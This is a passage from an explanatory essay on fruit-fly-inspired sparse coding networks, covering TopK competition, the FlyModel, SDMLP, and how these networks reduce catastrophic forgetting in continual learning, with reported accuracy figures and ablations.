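Also in 2017, Pehlevan, Genkin and Chklovskii derived the inhibitory neuron from a mathematical goal, starting with k-means clustering, which sorts inputs into k groups around learned centers. In their model, each Kenyon cell's learned input weights represent one center, and its activity measures how strongly an odor belongs to that group. A single inhibitory neuron makes the activities for each odor add up to a fixed total, but the number of active cells can vary, as with sparsemax in the previous section.

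Liang and colleagues' network also learns its input weights. Its input has 40,000 entries, half for a target word and half for the words around it. It has only 400 "Kenyon cells", so unlike the fly's circuit, it has fewer of these cells than inputs. During training, only the most strongly driven unit changes its weights, which move toward the current input, with rare words counting for more. If all words were equally common, this learning rule would reduce to a form of k-means. After training, the k most strongly driven units output 1 and the others output 0. Liang and colleagues call this a "crude mathematical approximation" of what the fly's neurons do.

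With 51 of the 400 units active, the network matched human similarity ratings less closely than GloVe did on all six sets. It was more accurate than GloVe at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (57.7% against 54.9%), but less accurate than the much larger language model BERT (61.2%). Training needed only two or three passes through the text, each taking between 8 and 24 minutes on three graphics processors.

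Learned weights helped most when few units were active. With four active units, the learned network beat the random expansion of GloVe embeddings on four of the six sets of word pairs, but with 128, the random expansion did better on all six. The random expansion had an advantage because it started from finished embeddings, while the learned network started from raw text.

This design must select only some units to be active, because if every unit output 1, all words would have the same code. On the MEN word-pair set, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.57 as k, the number of active units, increased from 4 to 32, then fell to 0.51 at 128. A threshold that left about 32 units active might have worked equally well.

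### Learning one task after another

An artificial network that learns several tasks in sequence often forgets the earlier ones, because training on a new task overwrites the weights that the old ones used. This is called catastrophic forgetting. In *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies* (2021), Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha proposed that sparse coding protects flies from it, and they built a network called the FlyModel on the same principle. They analyzed and tested the model further in *Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting With Associative Learning* (2023).

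The FlyModel has fixed, random connections from its inputs to about 40 times as many units, each of which sums about a tenth of the inputs. TopK keeps a fixed number of units active, about 5% in the fly's case. When the network learns that an input belongs to a class, it strengthens the connections from the active units to that class's output and leaves every other weight unchanged. The fly achieves a similar result by weakening connections to the output neurons for the opposite behavior.

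The winner-take-all step makes similar inputs easier to separate. If a fraction $f$ of the units is active and two inputs have a cosine similarity of $s$, the share of active units they have in common is at most roughly

$$f^{\,1-s}.$$

This version of the formula applies to random weights drawn from a normal distribution. With 5% of the units active, two unrelated inputs ($s=0$) share about 5% of their active units, as in the earlier calculation for random codes. Inputs with a similarity of 0.5 share about 22%. With 30% active, the shares are 30% and 55%.

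Shen and colleagues tested the FlyModel on 20 classes of images, ten of handwritten digits and ten of clothing. The network learned two classes at a time and then had to choose among all the classes it had seen. At the end, it classified 75% of the images correctly, at least 19 percentage points more than competing methods that protected important weights, stored old examples or replayed imitations of old activity. A network that retrained on all the classes together scored 11 points higher than the FlyModel.

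To test what the competition contributed, Shen and colleagues removed only the winner-take-all step and kept the random expansion. Accuracy, averaged over two ways of training the output connections, fell from 64% to 7%, close to the 5% expected from guessing. This is strong evidence that the winner-take-all step itself prevents forgetting in this network. It doesn't show that the number of active units has to be exact, because the experiment compared winner-take-all with a dense code, not with a threshold that keeps the same number of units active on average.

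The learning rule also affected accuracy. When the network kept the winner-take-all step but used ordinary training, which can change every output weight, accuracy fell from 75% to 54%. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it fell from 41% to 21%.

In *Structural features of the fly olfactory circuit mitigate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, Zou, Zang and Ji (2025) varied the fraction of active units in a similar network, which also had fixed random weights and an exact k. The network learned ten simulated odors, two at a time. With fewer active units it forgot less, but with very few it learned new odors less well. The best active fraction was about 1%, lower than in real flies, and the researchers expect it to differ for other tasks and networks.

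They also added the circuit to a pretrained image network. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 22% with ordinary training, but by only 8% with a training method that already protected important weights. The comparison network had no Kenyon-cell layer, so the improvement could have come from the expansion, the random wiring, the competition or a combination.

### A TopK layer with learned weights

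*Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (Bricken, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar design from sparse distributed memory, Pentti Kanerva's 1988 theory of memory. In that theory, each unit has a fixed random address and a store. To save a pattern, the model adds it to the stores of all units whose addresses are close enough to it. To recall the pattern, the model adds up the stores of the units whose addresses are close to a query.

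A fixed limit on distance works for random patterns, but real data are clustered, so some units store too many patterns and others store none. Also in 1988, James Keeler proposed letting the limit vary so that exactly k units respond to each pattern. Bricken and colleagues adopted this idea, using TopK in place of an inhibitory neuron, and let the network learn the addresses as ordinary input weights.

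They call the resulting network SDMLP. Its weights can't be negative, its units have no offsets, and each unit's input weights always have a total length of one. Its version of TopK also subtracts the cutoff from the winners:

$$a_i^*=\max(0,\;a_i-I),$$

where $a_i$ is a unit's activation and $I$ is the $(k+1)$th largest activation. With activations of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 and $k=3$, the outputs are 6, 4 and 2 instead of standard TopK's 10, 8 and 6. The inhibitory loop derived earlier also subtracts its cutoff from every winner, but it doesn't guarantee exactly k of them.

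Subtraction greatly reduced forgetting. In the main test, SDMLP reached 63% accuracy with subtraction and 38% with standard TopK. Bricken and colleagues suspect that subtraction adjusts how fast units learn. If the strongest loser is almost as active as the winners, the winners' outputs are close to zero and their weights change little. Their weights change more when few units compete for an input. However, standard TopK was more accurate while the network was learning a single large task, before the sequence of tasks began.

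### A k that falls during training

Dead units are especially harmful in this setting, because a new task then has to overwrite more of the units that earlier tasks used. Bricken and colleagues therefore start with every unit active and lower k in a straight line:

$$k_t=\max\left(k_{\mathrm{target}},\;\left\lfloor k_{\max}-\frac{t\,(k_{\max}-k_{\mathrm{target}})}{s}\right\rfloor\right).$$

Here $t$ is the number of passes through the data so far, and $s$ is the number of passes over which k declines. If k falls from 1,000 to 10 over 100 passes, it is 505 after 50 passes. Without this decline, accuracy was 35% instead of 63%.

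Makhzani and Frey had used a similar schedule, but Bricken and colleagues give it a biological rationale. They cite evidence from animals other than the fly that GABA excites newly formed neurons and inhibits them only once they mature, as the concentration of chloride inside them changes. An inhibitory neuron could therefore first help every cell learn and later make the cells compete. In a more realistic version of the method, each unit switches from excitation to inhibition after it has been active a certain number of times. Lowering k worked equally well as long as all weights were positive.

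The choice of training algorithm affected dead units too. Many algorithms, including the widely used Adam, keep a running average of past updates. A unit outside the top k therefore keeps changing in an outdated direction, and when it becomes active again, its first updates can be several times too large. Accuracy was 23% with Adam and 63% with plain gradient descent. Bricken and colleagues expect this problem in any network with sparse activity, which would include TopK autoencoders.

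Training SDMLP together with the image network that supplied its input also caused trouble. Many units died, probably because the input kept changing. Sparse autoencoders normally avoid this problem because the language model stays fixed while the autoencoder trains.

### Scores and ablations

The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. A pretrained network first reduced each image to 256 numbers. SDMLP and the methods compared with it then learned two classes at a time, usually with 2,000 passes through each pair, and had to choose among all ten. A network that could classify only the last pair would score about 20%. The table includes EWC and MAS, which protect the weights most important for earlier tasks.

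| Network | 1,000 units | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU network | not given | 21% |
| Ordinary network with TopK, k = 10 | 29% | not given |
| EWC | 67% | 65% |
| MAS | 69% | 67% |
| FlyModel | 70% | 82% |
| SDMLP, k = 10 | 63% | 71% |
| SDMLP with EWC, k = 10 | 83% | 86% |
| Network trained on all classes at once | 93% | 93% |

With 1,000 units and $k=1$, SDMLP matched the FlyModel at 70%. The FlyModel gained much more from extra units, probably because random, fixed weights need a large population to cover the possible inputs. The FlyModel reached 58% on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 units, compared with 43% for SDMLP and 51% for SDMLP with EWC. It also needed only one pass through each task.

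These scores don't isolate the effect of competition as clearly as Shen and colleagues' ablation does. Bricken and colleagues changed many parts of SDMLP one at a time, but their main ablations don't include a version without TopK. The ordinary ReLU network lacks TopK, but it also lacks SDMLP's other changes. Their best evidence is that smaller values of k generally led to less forgetting, though they also lowered accuracy on the large task that came first.

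TopK did little by itself. On handwritten digits, adding it to an ordinary network raised accuracy only from 21% to 22%. SDMLP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 63% to 20% without the rule that keeps each unit's weights at length one. A few units then grew large weights, won the competition for inputs from every task, and overwrote what they had learned. The FlyModel's units can't take over like this, because their input weights never change and each unit has about the same number of equally strong connections. Competition may therefore prevent forgetting only if different units win for different tasks, which learned weights don't guarantee.

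Hines, Nordström and Barron (2026), in *A neuromorphic model of the insect visual system for natural image processing*, use another method to stop a few units from dominating. Their network turns images into a code of 1,024 Kenyon cells, of which TopK keeps about 5%. It learns the input weights, but a fixed random pattern determines which inputs each cell receives. Before choosing the winners, the network divides each cell's activation by

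$$\theta_i=1+2\max(0,\;\mu_i-\rho),$$

where $\mu_i$ is how often the cell has recently been active and $\rho$ is the target rate. With a target of 5%, a cell that has been active for 25% of images has a $\theta$ of 1.4, so an activation of 7 competes as if it were 5. If the cell still wins, its output remains 7. This combines an exact k for each image with a correction for overactive cells, much like the threshold adjustment that Abdelrahman and colleagues proposed for real Kenyon cells.

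Hines and colleagues also built a version with spiking neurons. It replaces TopK with learned firing dynamics and thresholds, so it has no exact k. In a simulated localization task, their model did better than shrinking the images, but this comparison tests the whole model rather than the competition alone.

### How researchers describe the parallel

Bricken and colleagues compare their network mainly with the cerebellum, where inhibitory Golgi cells suppress a large population of granule cells. They say that humans, fruit flies and electric fish share this kind of circuit. They base their claim that an inhibitory neuron can approximate TopK partly on the fly, citing Lin and colleagues' 2014 experiments as "strong evidence of Top-K being approximated in the Drosophila Mushroom Body". They consider the evidence from mammals more complicated, because some recordings have found dense activity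 in granule cells.

"Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner" argues that a real inhibitory neuron probably couldn't keep exactly k cells active, because its connections differ in strength and the sum of its inputs doesn't determine how many cells are firing. But the paper suggests that a reasonable approximation is possible. Besides the fly experiments, it cites inhibitory cells in the retina, which adjust their connections precisely enough to calculate the average activity of thousands of light-sensitive cells. It also reports a simulation with 1,000 excitatory neurons and equally strong inhibitory connections, in which about 200 neurons stayed active for each of 50 images. In SDMLP, the cutoff that TopK needed was also roughly the average activation of all the units, which a neuron could calculate from their sum. But this average covers activations before inhibition, while the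 fly's APL neuron gets most of its input from Kenyon cells whose activity it has already reduced.

The 2023 paper also says that TopK fits the wiring of many brain regions with inhibitory neurons, and it cites Makhzani and Frey's sparse autoencoders as evidence that TopK makes networks easier to interpret. It does not compare those autoencoders with the fly in any detail.

Trenton Bricken, the paper's first author, later worked on sparse autoencoders for language models. The doctoral thesis *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) covers both lines of research and presents sparsity as the link between them. Its introduction traces the autoencoders to research on how the brain represents images, and suggests that brains may also store more features than they have neurons. It mentions fruit flies in connection with sparse distributed memory, not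 the autoencoders.
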